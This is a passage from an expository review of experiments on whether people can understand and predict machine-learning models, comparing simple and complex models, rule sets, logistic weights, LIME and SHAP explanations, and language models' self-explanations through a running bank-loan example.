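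On the prediction task, people could also have scored about equally well on the forest and the linear model just by guessing the true answer. Bell and colleagues did not measure how well people could guess the outputs without any information about the models, so we can't tell how much of the scores came from what people already knew about students and houses.

Everyone in the surveys saw how important the inputs were, so the surveys never tested a black box without any explanation. They compared a forest, presented with a short summary of its behaviour and sometimes attributions, to simpler models presented with the same kind of summary and a diagram or formula. Their best-supported finding is that adding a tree diagram or a formula to such a summary did not reliably help people with these two tasks and sometimes hindered them.

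Bell and colleagues argue that people can understand a forest because users can know what a system does without knowing how it works, just as most people can operate a television without being able to say how it forms a picture. The distinction is sound, and knowing what the model does may be enough for a teacher choosing students for tutoring. But people learn what a television does by using it for years, and it does the same thing every time they press a button. One correct prediction about one student is weak evidence that a user knows a forest that well. The researchers say they don't support the unrestricted use of black boxes, and they ask others to repeat the study in more areas of policy.

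The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the apartment experiments, showing people a model helped them predict its output when it had two inputs but not when it had eight. The models in Bell and colleagues' surveys could draw on 33 facts about each student and 20 about each house. If the benefit of seeing a model shrinks as quickly with added inputs as the apartment results suggest, the surveys may have had little benefit to detect. The apartment experiments were also more sensitive, because they measured errors in dollars over ten cases, after practice.

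### Whether too much information is to blame

Both teams blame information overload. In Bell and colleagues' education survey, 20% of people shown the forest without attributions reported being confused, compared with 27% for the tree, 38% for the forest with attributions and 53% for the linear model. Because people were randomly assigned to the presentations, the presentations probably caused these differences.

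It is less clear that confusion made people worse at the tasks. Confused education workers predicted the models' outputs less well than those who were not confused, except when they saw the forest without attributions. Bell and colleagues take this to mean that extra information hurt the confused group and helped the others. But people who are bad at such tasks may also be more easily confused, regardless of what they are shown. That exception is also based on only 14 confused people.

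In the apartment experiments, overload is a plausible explanation for the poor results with eight visible weights. It is less plausible for the two-input model, which has only two weights and a constant and was the only model used in the fourth experiment. In the first two experiments, people who saw eight weights gave more sensible estimates for the strangest apartment than people who saw two. Overload does not predict this difference, though Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues can attribute it to anchoring, because people with the two-input model had predicted that model's price more accurately.

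Seeing the weights may instead have persuaded people. A formula that adds $350,000 per bathroom gives people a reason to think that an apartment with three bathrooms should cost $1.5 million. In a small trial run before the third experiment, people who saw the two-input model began to make estimates close to its predictions before they saw them. The researchers suspect that these participants had learned the weights.

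Bauer and colleagues (2023) report a similar effect of explanations on laypeople playing an investment game and on property experts estimating listing prices for German apartments. Some participants saw only a model's predictions, while others also saw explanations of how its inputs contributed. The explanations changed how much weight people gave to the available information and how they thought things worked. If the same happened in New York, a warning about the odd layout would have helped by giving people a reason to doubt the formula rather than by relieving an overload. The fourth experiment cannot show which account is right, and its participants did not explain their reasoning.

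### Replications and later comparisons

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues have published their data and code, so others can check these analyses. Their second experiment is a close replication of the first. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) tested how far the findings generalise, using a similar group of online workers and a related task, pricing Airbnb listings.

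The 796 participants saw charts of the most important inputs for two models and had to choose which model would be more accurate in practice. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The New York model was the correct choice because the test used New York listings. Some participants saw the weights of a linear model, either ridge or lasso. Others saw SHAP attributions for a black box, and a control group saw random numbers presented as an explanation. Within each city, the researchers matched the accuracy of the ridge, lasso and black-box models.

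| Explanation | Correct choices, 19 inputs | Correct choices, 8 further inputs added |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge weights | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso weights | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP attributions | 52.6% | 69.5% |

With the smaller set of inputs, people chose correctly most often with the ridge model, though hardly more often than chance. With more inputs, they did worst with the ridge model and best with SHAP. The control group, which saw a chart of random numbers, still chose correctly 60% of the time with more inputs, perhaps because many people picked the model with the lower displayed error, which was the right choice in six of the ten comparisons. SHAP's 69.5% was about nine points better than the control group's result. Without a control group, it would have looked like a gain of almost 20 points over guessing.

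Varying the number of inputs in the chart from 1 to 19 had no detectable effect. This is compatible with the apartment experiments, which tested whether people could predict what a model would do, whereas this one tested whether they could choose the better of two models. Dinu and colleagues agree, and question only whether being able to predict a model's output is a good proxy for interpretability in general.

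*Rules or Weights?* (2026) helps to explain why the linear model and the tree gave Bell and colleagues different results. In that study, 340 people predicted an AI's decisions using weights, decision-tree rules or both. Weights helped most with decisions about wine quality, where the inputs had roughly linear effects, and rules helped most with decisions about whether mushrooms were edible, where the pattern was less linear. People also found it harder to predict how a decision would change than to predict a new one, and neither of the equal-accuracy studies included that harder task.

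Other researchers have had equally accurate simple and complex models but have not used them to test understanding. In *Stop overkilling simple tasks with black-box models and use transparent models instead* (2023), three neural networks classified images with very high accuracy, and so did a decision tree that used only each image's average colour. The intended users took part only in a pilot study of their attitudes to the models and explanations.

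Xuan and colleagues chose a decision tree and a linear model for their study of over-reading partly because the two tend to perform about equally well after tuning. They left out black-box models, such as random forests, because explanations of these models are approximations that may be wrong. If people had misjudged such a model, the researchers could not have known whether the mistake came from the people or the explanations.

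## Experiments on the size and form of a model

In the apartment experiments, seeing a model's weights helped people predict its output when it had two inputs but not when it had eight. Other researchers have varied a model's size in smaller steps, or kept its outputs the same and changed the form in which people see it. Nearly all of their models are small enough to work through by hand, yet people still made mistakes on many of them.

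### Trees, formulas and networks worked by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues asked 1,000 people to work through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The data were artificial and had at most five inputs, labelled with letters so that nobody could answer from general knowledge. The data were also so easy to classify that all the models were right on every test case. The models therefore agreed on every test case, which equal accuracy below 100% would not guarantee.

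Participants followed a diagram for the tree and, for the other two models, filled in a form that listed which numbers to multiply and add. The network's form repeated these steps for each of its units, and one network with only two inputs took 18 multiplications. Participants then saw the same case with one input slightly changed and gave the new output. They could look at their earlier working but had no new blank form.

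The researchers balanced the cases so that guessing would score 50% on each task. They kept the answers of 930 people who passed a simple check and said they had tried.

| Model | Original case correct | Changed case correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

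Slack and colleagues conclude that trees and logistic regression are interpretable in this limited sense and that neural networks are not, but they require only that people do better than chance on both tasks. The score for logistic regression on the original case is 0.27 after correcting for chance. If everyone either did the calculation properly or guessed, only about a quarter did it properly, even with every step written out.

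On the changed case, people did no better with the network than they might have by guessing. They had just calculated its output, but learned very little from this about how a small change would affect it. In a logistic regression, changing an input changes the total by that input's weight times the size of the change. In the network, the change passes through several units, each of which outputs zero whenever its total is negative, so the change may grow or vanish. As philosophers have objected, people can evidently follow a procedure correctly without understanding the model.

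### Counting operations

Slack and colleagues wanted a measure that would predict how hard any model is to work through, and chose the number of operations a computer needs to produce one output. Each test in a tree takes three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the path has ended, and choosing a branch. The end point takes two more. For a path with d tests:

operations = 3d + 2

This gives 17 operations for five tests and 32 for ten. The bank's rule list, drawn as a tree, takes at most 8 operations. The bank's forest takes 16,000, not counting the vote.

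For comparison, suppose the bank also had this linear model, which predicts default if the score is above zero:

score = 0.9 × missed payments + 2 × debts in years of income − 2

An applicant with one missed payment and debts of 0.8 years' income scores 0.9 + 1.6 − 2 = 0.5, so the model predicts default. That takes two multiplications, an addition, a subtraction and a comparison, or five operations. With k inputs, a hand count gives 2k + 1. (The researchers' program logged operations as the models ran, so its totals may be higher.)

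By this count the formula is easier than the two-test tree, but most people would surely disagree, because the count treats multiplying two decimals as no harder than checking whether a path in a diagram has ended.

The form for logistic regression also had an unnecessary step. People had to convert the score into a probability and check whether it was above 0.5, which is true exactly when the score is above zero. The network's form ended with the same step. The forms may therefore have caused some of the mistakes on both models.

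People took longer as the number of operations rose, and some spent more than half an hour on a network. Accuracy clearly fell only for trees. The researchers suggest that the other two kinds of model varied too little in size to show a trend. People consistently failed on the largest networks, so the researchers suspected a limit of about 100 operations. But no tree or logistic regression in the study was that large, so the cause may have been the type of model rather than its size.

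### What makes a set of rules slow to use

An operation count also doesn't reflect how a model is written. Two related studies examined this with rule sets, which are like the bank's rule list except that the rules can be read in any order. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, recruited 600 people, and Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, recruited 900. The researchers wrote the rules themselves, describing which foods an imaginary alien liked or which medicines it needed, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge.

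In the earlier study, people only checked whether a recommendation followed from the rules. In the later one, they also produced recommendations and judged whether changing one fact about the alien would make a recommendation right or wrong. The researchers measured how many seconds each kind of complexity added to a correct answer:

| Change to the rule set | Narayanan and colleagues: food | Narayanan and colleagues: medicine | Lage and colleagues: food | Lage and colleagues: medicine |
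|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in the output | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more intermediate concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Naming the concepts separately | 15.3 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more repetition of a relevant fact | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Intermediate concepts added the most time per item. In one rule set, an alien that was coughing or checking the news counted as "windy", and a later rule used that word. The researchers had expected such names to help, but people were faster when the later rule repeated "coughing or checking the news". A bank that defined "overstretched" in one rule and used it in another might slow its officers down too. Such names may be more useful if they are familiar or recur often, but neither study tested this.

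Narayanan and colleagues compare a named concept to a name for one unit in a neural network. If the comparison holds, neural networks are full of the kind of complexity that is most demanding for people, and their units have no names.

Repetition had little effect, and Lage and colleagues could not distinguish it from zero. They point out that designers of rule sets have worked hard to stop rules from overlapping, and suggest that length and new concepts deserve more attention. Their evidence on length is weaker than their evidence on concepts. (Their text and their table disagree about whether the food or the medicine version showed a significant effect of length.)

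More complex rules had little effect on people's accuracy. In the earlier study, accuracy fell slightly when the rules had more lines and, in the medicine version, rose slightly when they had more concepts, perhaps because harder rules made people concentrate. Lage and colleagues found no significant effect of complexity on accuracy, but they had told people to put accuracy before speed, so people probably took longer over harder rules instead.

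They also excluded more than half of their recruits, nearly all for failing practice questions. Some of these people may have been rushing to get paid. But the results describe only people who could already use rule sets, which are among the models that researchers most often call interpretable.

The type of question affected accuracy more than the complexity of the rules did. In the experiments on length, the odds of a right answer were about a fifth to a quarter as high when people judged the effect of a changed fact as when they produced a recommendation. Someone who gets 90% of recommendations right would then get only about 62% to 69% of the changes right. Refused applicants face this harder type of question when they want to know what would have changed the decision.

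In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) gave 69 people 98 questions about classification trees with up to eleven end points. The best predictor of a question's difficulty was how deep in the tree a person had to go to answer it, which mattered more than the tree's size. This supports Lipton's suggestion that a model's total size and the work needed for one prediction are separate standards.

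### The same decisions in a different form

Two models can give the same output in every case and still differ in how easily people learn and use them. *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping* (Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues, 2026) showed this with three models for deciding whether a vehicle approaching a military checkpoint was hostile. All three used the same yes-or-no facts: whether the vehicle had several occupants, whether it slowed down, and whether there were other signs of a threat.

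The sparse tree could lead to a decision after any question. If a vehicle had several occupants, for example, the decision was to let it pass, and no more questions were needed. The complete tree always required answers to all three questions, and the risk table listed all eight combinations of answers. Each of 186 people, few with any military experience, had three minutes to learn one model and then applied it to videos of approaching vehicles. They continued until they had classified every combination correctly five times in a row, which took at least 40 trials. Later, they had to reproduce the model in an unannounced memory test.

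| | Sparse tree | Complete tree | Risk table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median trials needed | 47 | 52.5 | 50.5 |
| Median time spent reading feedback | 136 seconds | 198 seconds | 227 seconds |
| Average error rate while applying the model | 10.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Perfect score on the memory test | 93.5% | 79.0% | 48.4% |

The sparse tree did best on every measure. Most of the effects are small or medium by the paper's own statistics, although the abstract describes them all as large. The clearest advantage is in memory, where almost twice as many people reproduced the sparse tree perfectly as did so for the table.

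Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, had reached the opposite conclusion about tables. People using decision tables were more accurate, faster and more confident than those using binary trees or either of two kinds of rules. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the participants were business students with no experience of any of the formats, who had to classify a case, check a statement against a model, and judge whether two models were equivalent.

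Both results could be right if tables are easy to look things up in and sparse trees are easy to remember. A loan officer with the model on her screen might then do better with a table, while a soldier who has to recall the model at a checkpoint might do better with a short tree. But the studies used different tables and trees, so this is only one possible explanation. Either way, calling a model "simple" is not enough without saying how people will use it.

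### Why logistic weights are hard to read

Logistic regression is a standard example of an interpretable model, and its weights look like those of an ordinary linear model. But they do not add to the probability. They add to the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Raising an input by one unit therefore multiplies the odds by a fixed number:

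new odds = old odds × e^weight

Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, give an example with a weight of about 1.61, which multiplies the odds by 5. Suppose two borrowers both raise the same input by one unit:

| | First borrower | Second borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Risk before | 10% | 25% |
| Odds before | 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111 | 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.333 |
| Odds after | 0.556 | 1.667 |
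| Risk after | 0.556 / 1.556 = 35.7% | 1.667 / 2.667 = 62.5% |

The same weight adds about 26 percentage points for one borrower and 37.5 for the other. For a borrower whose risk is already 90%, it would add less than 8. To work out these numbers from the weight, a reader has to know the borrower's current risk and do the conversion.

The researchers propose a linear substitute that divides each weight by about 5.2, adds the results directly to the probability, and limits the total to between 0 and 1. The weight of 1.61 then adds about 31 percentage points to both borrowers' estimated risk. The substitute's probability is above 50% exactly when the original's is, so at that cut-off the two models make the same yes-or-no decisions and are equally accurate. But their risk estimates differ, and the substitute rounds risks below about 7% down to zero.

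To compare the two, the researchers surveyed colleagues who work on AI at the bank JPMorgan Chase, and analysed answers from 36 of them. In each scenario, they showed people two-input versions of both models, with their weights and current outputs, and asked what would happen to the outputs if one input changed. With the linear version, people were 3 to 16 percentage points better at predicting the direction of the output's change, and 23 to 50 points better at predicting its size. With the logistic version, the most common answer was "don't know". Even so, most people said that neither model was easier to use.

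The researchers conclude that logistic models are less interpretable than their linear versions. But they did not tell participants what kind of model the weights came from. A specialist who knew it was logistic could have looked up the formula and worked out the answer. The survey therefore shows that even experts can't infer how a logistic model behaves from its weights and a few examples. This is still a serious problem for a bank that publishes only its model's weights, since most of its customers will know less than these participants.

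### Whether people understand the inputs

Even a short rule is useless to a reader who does not know what its inputs mean. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, had people rate how well they understood each input in two data sets, one about customers leaving a telecoms company and the other about physical signs of smoking. For each data set, they then trained one forest on the five most informative inputs and another on the five that people understood best from a longer list of informative ones. In the smoking data, the second forest used age and weight in place of a liver enzyme and serum creatinine.

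Choosing more familiar inputs barely changed the forests' balanced accuracy, which went from 75.4% to 75.3% for the telecoms data and from 75.4% to 75.5% for the smoking data. Limiting the model to five inputs may have reduced accuracy more, since a forest that used all 24 inputs in the smoking data had a balanced accuracy of 83.1%.

The researchers turned feature attributions for each forest into short written explanations. When 60 people saw pairs of explanations for the same case, they chose the one with more familiar inputs as easier to understand an estimated 64.5% of the time for telecoms and about 71.5% for smoking. A separate group of 59 people rated the explanations one at a time, and the differences were not significant. Direct comparison may be more sensitive, but both groups reported their own understanding, and nobody had to predict what either forest would do. People may therefore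 have understood the explanations better without learning more about the hundreds of tests in each forest.

### From small models to very large ones

These experiments show that people can't understand the bank's forest by reading it and working through it. People made many mistakes on calculations that took a few dozen steps, and the forest takes thousands. This conclusion would hold even if the trend in accuracy were quite different from the one Slack and colleagues found.

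Any more exact extrapolation is unreliable. A set of 500 full trees of ten levels, written out as rules, has 512,000 lines, one for each end point. A person would need between six days and three weeks without a break to work through them at the one to four seconds per line measured for rule sets. Nobody tested more than ten lines, though, and the two studies' estimates of the time per line differ by a factor of about three. People would also stop calculating and try something else within the first day.

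People took shortcuts even with small models. In the apartment experiments, most of those who could see a two-input formula seem to have estimated its output instead of calculating it. Keller and colleagues found that eight users of the complete tree and nine users of the table had replaced their model with a shorter rule of their own, compared with one user of the sparse tree. The shorter rules worked because the model was equivalent to a short rule. A forest's accuracy does not guarantee that it is also equivalent to one.

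A forest can also be easier to predict than its size suggests, because its trees vote. Suppose 70% of the bank's trees predict default for an applicant. If the officer worked through 25 trees chosen at random, there would be about a 98% chance that most of them predicted default. She would need 250 tests instead of 5,000, and a mistake in one tree would rarely change the majority. The shortcut would be unreliable when the trees were almost evenly split, and she would not learn from it why the forest made its prediction.

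The participants also had far less experience with the models than a real user would. They used each model for a few minutes, often with meaningless inputs, while a loan officer may see a forest's outputs for thousands of applicants she knows something about. Experiments in which people work through models by hand cannot measure what people learn from long use, and don't show how much a good explanation could speed up that learning.

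## Experiments on explaining complex models to people

The loan officer cannot work through the bank's forest by hand, but she might not need to if a separate program could explain its decisions to her. Such post-hoc explanations are usually far shorter than the model they describe. Researchers have tested whether they let people predict the output of models too complex to follow step by step. Most of these tests used neural networks, and most found little or no benefit.

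### How LIME and SHAP produce an explanation

LIME and SHAP, the feature-attribution methods mentioned earlier, can both work by running the model many times on altered inputs. Suppose that 60% of the forest's trees predict default for an applicant, and that the bank treats this share as her risk. LIME explains it in four steps:

1. Make perhaps 1,000 altered copies of her record.
2. Run the forest on every copy.
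3. Weight each copy by how closely it resembles the real record.
4. Fit a linear formula to the forest's outputs on the weighted copies.

In the last step, the program looks for the formula that minimises:

sum over all copies of: closeness × (forest's output − formula's output)²

The resulting linear surrogate describes the forest only for applicants similar to this one. It might add 12 percentage points of risk for each missed payment and 3 for each month's income the applicant owes. Another applicant would get a different formula, and so might this one if the program measured similarity differently.

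SHAP uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a group's winnings among its members. In the bank's case, the program divides the gap between the applicant's risk and the average risk. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the forest used only two facts. The program fixes the "known" facts at the applicant's values, fills in the others from past borrowers' records and averages the forest's outputs:

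| Facts treated as known | Forest's average output |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Missed payments | 35% |
| Debts | 25% |
| Both | 60% |

Adding missed payments first raises the risk by 20 points, but adding them after debts raises it by 35. SHAP averages the two and credits missed payments with 27.5 points. Debts get the average of 25 and 10, or 17.5. The credits add up to 45 points, exactly the gap between 15% and 60%. In general:

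credit for a fact = average change in output from adding that fact, over all possible orders

Ten facts have more than 3.6 million orders, so programs sample them or use shortcuts that exploit the structure of trees.

SHAP compares the applicant with past borrowers, some of whom also missed payments, so a credit of 27.5 points does not mean that her risk would have been 27.5 points lower if she had missed no payments. LIME's formula does approximate the effect of small changes.

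### Five methods in a controlled test

Hase and Bansal ran an early controlled test of whether such explanations help. They used the before-and-after design described above and collected 2,166 predictions in 39 test sessions with undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified film reviews with 81% accuracy, and another used census records to predict with 83% accuracy who earned more than $50,000.

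The table shows the change in people's accuracy in percentage points. The left pair of results groups the predictions by data, and the right pair groups the same predictions by type of test.

| Method and what it shows | Film reviews | Income records | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME: five inputs with weights | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor: a rule that nearly guarantees the output | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
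| Prototype: the most similar known case | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary: step-by-step edits that flip the output | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite: all four together | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of these gains, only LIME's on income records and Prototype's on counterfactual simulation were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, one such result would be likely by luck alone. But each method had only a handful of users per data set, and most estimates are uncertain by about ten points in either direction, so the study could have missed useful gains. Combining four methods brought no clear benefit, although people rated the combination among the best.

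Prototype also differs from the other methods because it replaces the original network with a new one that classifies a case by its resemblance to known cases. The new network was almost as accurate as the original on reviews and 1.6 points less accurate on income. Its success is therefore evidence for building a network that is easier to explain, but we learn little from it about explaining an existing one.

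In one case, LIME's attribution was misleading. The network rated a review favourable, and LIME gave each of five words a weight below 0.04, against a constant of 0.91. The rating flipped when the researchers changed three of those words, although anyone reading the weights would expect it to stay the same. Only 7 of 13 predictions about this review were right, and no method had improved on the earlier guesses.

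Inaccurate explanations probably cause some of these poor results, since Baer and colleagues found that people predicted less well when a heatmap missed the relevant part of a curve. But inaccuracy can't be the only cause. Bell and colleagues got mixed results from adding SHAP attributions to a forest, and people can struggle even when an explanation consists of the model's own weights.

### Predicting a model and manipulating it

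*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) gave people much more practice. It used two models that distinguished genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. A linear model with a weight for each word was right on 87.8% of reviews, and BERT, a large neural network for language, was right on 89.8%. This is close to a test with equal accuracy, but the linear model has too many weights to count as simple in the sense used here.

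The 173 participants first guessed a model's output for a review. They then edited the review to make the model less confident, watching its output change as they typed. In the 20 practice reviews, most groups also saw explanations in the form of highlighted words, which changed with each edit. The 10 test reviews had no explanations. The average participant saw the model's output for about 225 different texts over 90 minutes.

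| Model | Explanation during practice | Outputs predicted correctly | Average fall in confidence, test reviews (points) | Test reviews flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 53.1% | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Linear | Its own weights | 54.5% | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| BERT | Weights of a linear surrogate | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
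| BERT | The same, with 40 cue words | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

(Integrated gradients is an attribution method that adds up how sensitive the output is to each word along a path from an empty input to the real one.)

None of the explanations, including the linear model's own weights, significantly improved people's predictions of either model. People seem to have learned very little about how either model would classify a review. Earlier research found that people are about 60% accurate at spotting fake reviews. By the formula given earlier, someone who ignored the model and guessed whether each review was genuine would correctly predict about 58% of either model's outputs, if their errors were independent of the model's. All the scores are close to 58%.

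In the editing task, by contrast, people who had seen the 40 cue words during practice lowered BERT's confidence by an estimated 14 points more than people without explanations, with a 95% interval of 9 to 20. The cue words were the 20 with the largest weights for each class in the surrogate, a linear model trained to copy BERT's outputs. The surrogate agreed with BERT on 88.2% of a large set of downloaded reviews. The advantages from the surrogate's weights alone and from the linear model's own weights were less certain. Arora and colleagues describe the latter as significant in their text, but the interval in their table includes zero.

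People with the cue words could thus change BERT's outputs more effectively, but they were no better at predicting them. Arora and colleagues suggest that people may learn a few associations without knowing how they combine. Knowing some words that help is enough to push a review towards "genuine", but predicting the output requires weighing those words against everything else in the review.

The cue words also apply to every review, while a highlight applies only to the review it appears in. People did pay attention to the highlights. With LIME, 67% of the first words they replaced were among the top fifth of highlighted words, the highest share for any method. But edits to those words changed BERT's confidence less than edits guided by integrated gradients or the surrogate. A refused borrower given an unhelpful attribution might likewise work hard to change the fact it highlights and see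 little change in her risk.

### Reasoning with rules and with weights

The surrogate succeeded in the editing task, which raises the question of what form a surrogate should take. In *Rules or Weights?*, the AI was a small neural network that was 85.0% accurate on wine quality and 78.2% on mushrooms. Participants saw a surrogate of the whole network as linear weights, as a decision tree of two or three levels, or alternating between the two. The researchers chose cases so that each surrogate matched the network on 90% of them.

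Anyone who followed the surrogate perfectly would therefore have predicted 90% of the outputs. With the explanation on screen, people using rules predicted 79% of the outputs for mushrooms and 75% for wine, while people using weights predicted 66% for mushrooms. When the researchers hid the explanation, accuracy with rules fell to 64% on both data sets. Accuracy with weights did not change significantly, and was 72% for wine with the explanation hidden.

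In the second task, participants had to change one fact about a wine or mushroom to reverse the network's output. For wine, they succeeded 44% of the time with weights and 27% with rules. Part of the difficulty came from the surrogate tree, which agreed with the network on most of the cases shown but not reliably on altered ones. Moving a wine just across one of the tree's thresholds often left the network's output unchanged.

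To find out how people reasoned, the researchers asked 24 students to think aloud. When shown weights, some did rough arithmetic, while others looked for unusually high or low facts and remembered which way each one moved the prediction. When shown a tree, they followed the branches. For the harder task, some worked backwards from the formula or changed a fact enough to cross a threshold in the tree. Others repeated a change they had made before.

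The researchers then built a computer model of a participant. Its simulated memory retains facts better if it has used them often and recently. It accumulates evidence before each prediction, so close cases take longer and produce more errors. It also chooses among the students' methods by their value:

value of a method = chance of success − cost of time × expected time

People differ in how much they value their time, and those who value it more will accept more mistakes to finish sooner. According to this model, people using the tree repeated an earlier change in about 43% of trials on the harder task because it was quick, even though it worked least often. For predicting wine quality, judging by eye was right 73% of the time and rough arithmetic 48%.

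These figures are inferences about what people did. The simulated scores correlated strongly with people's average scores across the conditions (0.91 for predicting outputs and 0.72 for reversing them), but the researchers had tuned the model to each participant's own answers. The fit makes their account plausible but doesn't show that it would predict new participants' answers. Every group had an explanation and learned the network's true output after each prediction, so the study can compare rules with weights but can't show how much either helped.

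### Language models' own explanations

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences, which should be easier to read than a list of weights. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether these explanations helped 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a related question, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer the related question. In another phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

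People correctly predicted 61.4% of the answers without explanations and 63.4% with them. This gain of 14 correct predictions in 700 could easily be chance, and the main results include no significance test. Yet people's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One participant read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others and applied this to a question about police officers. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail leading someone away from a correct prediction.

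They also used other language models in place of people, on a wider set of questions. Explanations improved a weaker model's predictions by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. On the questions that people had also answered, machine and human yes-or-no predictions matched only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. The models' large gains are therefore poor evidence about what people would learn.

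Two later studies used only machine predictors. In June, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had one language model predict how three others would answer questions about a passage. The gains in exact matches, in percentage points, depended heavily on the kind of explanation:

| Explanation of the first answer | Gain |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18 to 24 |
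| The most influential sentence in the passage | 10 to 17 |
| A justification written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| The most influential words | −1 to 1 |

Much of the benefit from written reasoning had little to do with which model wrote it. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18. Any sound reasoning about the passage would help a predictor find the right answer, which the models often give. Predicting the right answer can also inflate a person's score in forward simulation.

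In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate knowledge of the model from knowledge of the task. They tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two facts. The models' own explanations raised the accuracy of five machine predictors by 3.8 to 10.8 points on average. They also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answers, even when those models were stronger. Like the smaller gain from borrowed reasoning in the June study, this suggests that the explanations contained some information specific to the model.

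However, for the models the researchers report in detail, all five predictors predicted wrongly after about 6% to 15% of the explanations. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and gave a principle of not intervening as its reason. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue again.

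*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question again, and that asking it for an explanation can make its answers worse. Neither happens with a forest that the bank leaves unchanged.

### Information that people cannot use

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (September 2026) proposes a way to measure, without involving people, how much an explanation reveals about a model. A program turns the explanation into one curve per input, reads each curve at a new case's value for that input, and adds up the results, as a person would with a GAM.

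For SHAP, each curve shows the average credit an input gets at each of its values. The program does not adjust the curves to improve the result, so a good score has to come from the explanation. Across 13 real data sets, SHAP's curves reproduced about 80% of the variation in the models' outputs, and LIME's about 54%. LIME's curves had roughly the right shapes but were too flat, and rescaling them raised its score to 76%. When the researchers shuffled the values along each curve, the outputs rebuilt from the curves were less accurate than predicting the model's average output every time.

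The curves can also predict the true outcomes. The predictor rebuilt from SHAP had an AUC of 0.895, compared with the earlier reported values of 0.917 for the black boxes and 0.900 for the additive model. Like a GAM's curves, these curves cannot show how inputs interact.

A score of 0.895 shows that a computer can extract a lot from the explanation. But one of the data sets has 57 inputs, so a person would have to read 57 curves, remember or write down the values and add them. The paper itself says that an explanation spread over forty inputs could score well and be useless in practice. In *Rules or Weights?*, people lost much of the available information even with far smaller surrogates. The surrogates matched the network on 90% of cases, but people who had the rules or, for mushrooms, the weights on screen predicted only 66% to 79% correctly.

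Choosing the shortest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Two measures reward explanations that concentrate on a few inputs. In the same paper, researchers damaged explanations by adding noise to the curves or shuffling them, and both measures scored the damaged version higher about two-thirds of the time. An explanation has to be both accurate and short enough to use, and doing well on one is little evidence of doing well on the other.

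### Explaining the forest or replacing it

The September paper also responds to Rudin's case for replacing black boxes in high-stakes decisions. It argues that its results count against replacing them but don't settle the question. The black boxes were more accurate than the additive model, and their explanations revealed nearly as much about the task as that model did, so a user could keep the extra accuracy and lose little insight.

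That argument depends on the black box being more accurate. If the bank's rule list and forest are both right on 85% of loans, the bank can replace the forest without losing accuracy, and the officer gets the exact reason for every decision. Rudin also points out that an explanation that matched a complex model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, while one that did not would sometimes be wrong. This objection is strong against surrogates of a whole model but weaker against explanations of a single decision, which can be exact without reproducing the rest of the model. However, LIME's formula is an approximation, and SHAP's credits, though they add up exactly, do not show an applicant what would have changed the result.

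It can still be worth explaining a complex model that is only as accurate as a simple one, because the people who receive its outputs often cannot replace it, and the two models may not rank risks equally well. Replacing the complex model also helps people understand decisions only if they can understand the replacement. In the hotel study, people who were given the linear model's weights predicted its outputs no better than others predicted BERT's. In the apartment experiments, showing people eight weights did not help either. Rudin's case for replacement is therefore much stronger when the simple model has three rules than when it is an additive model with dozens of curves.

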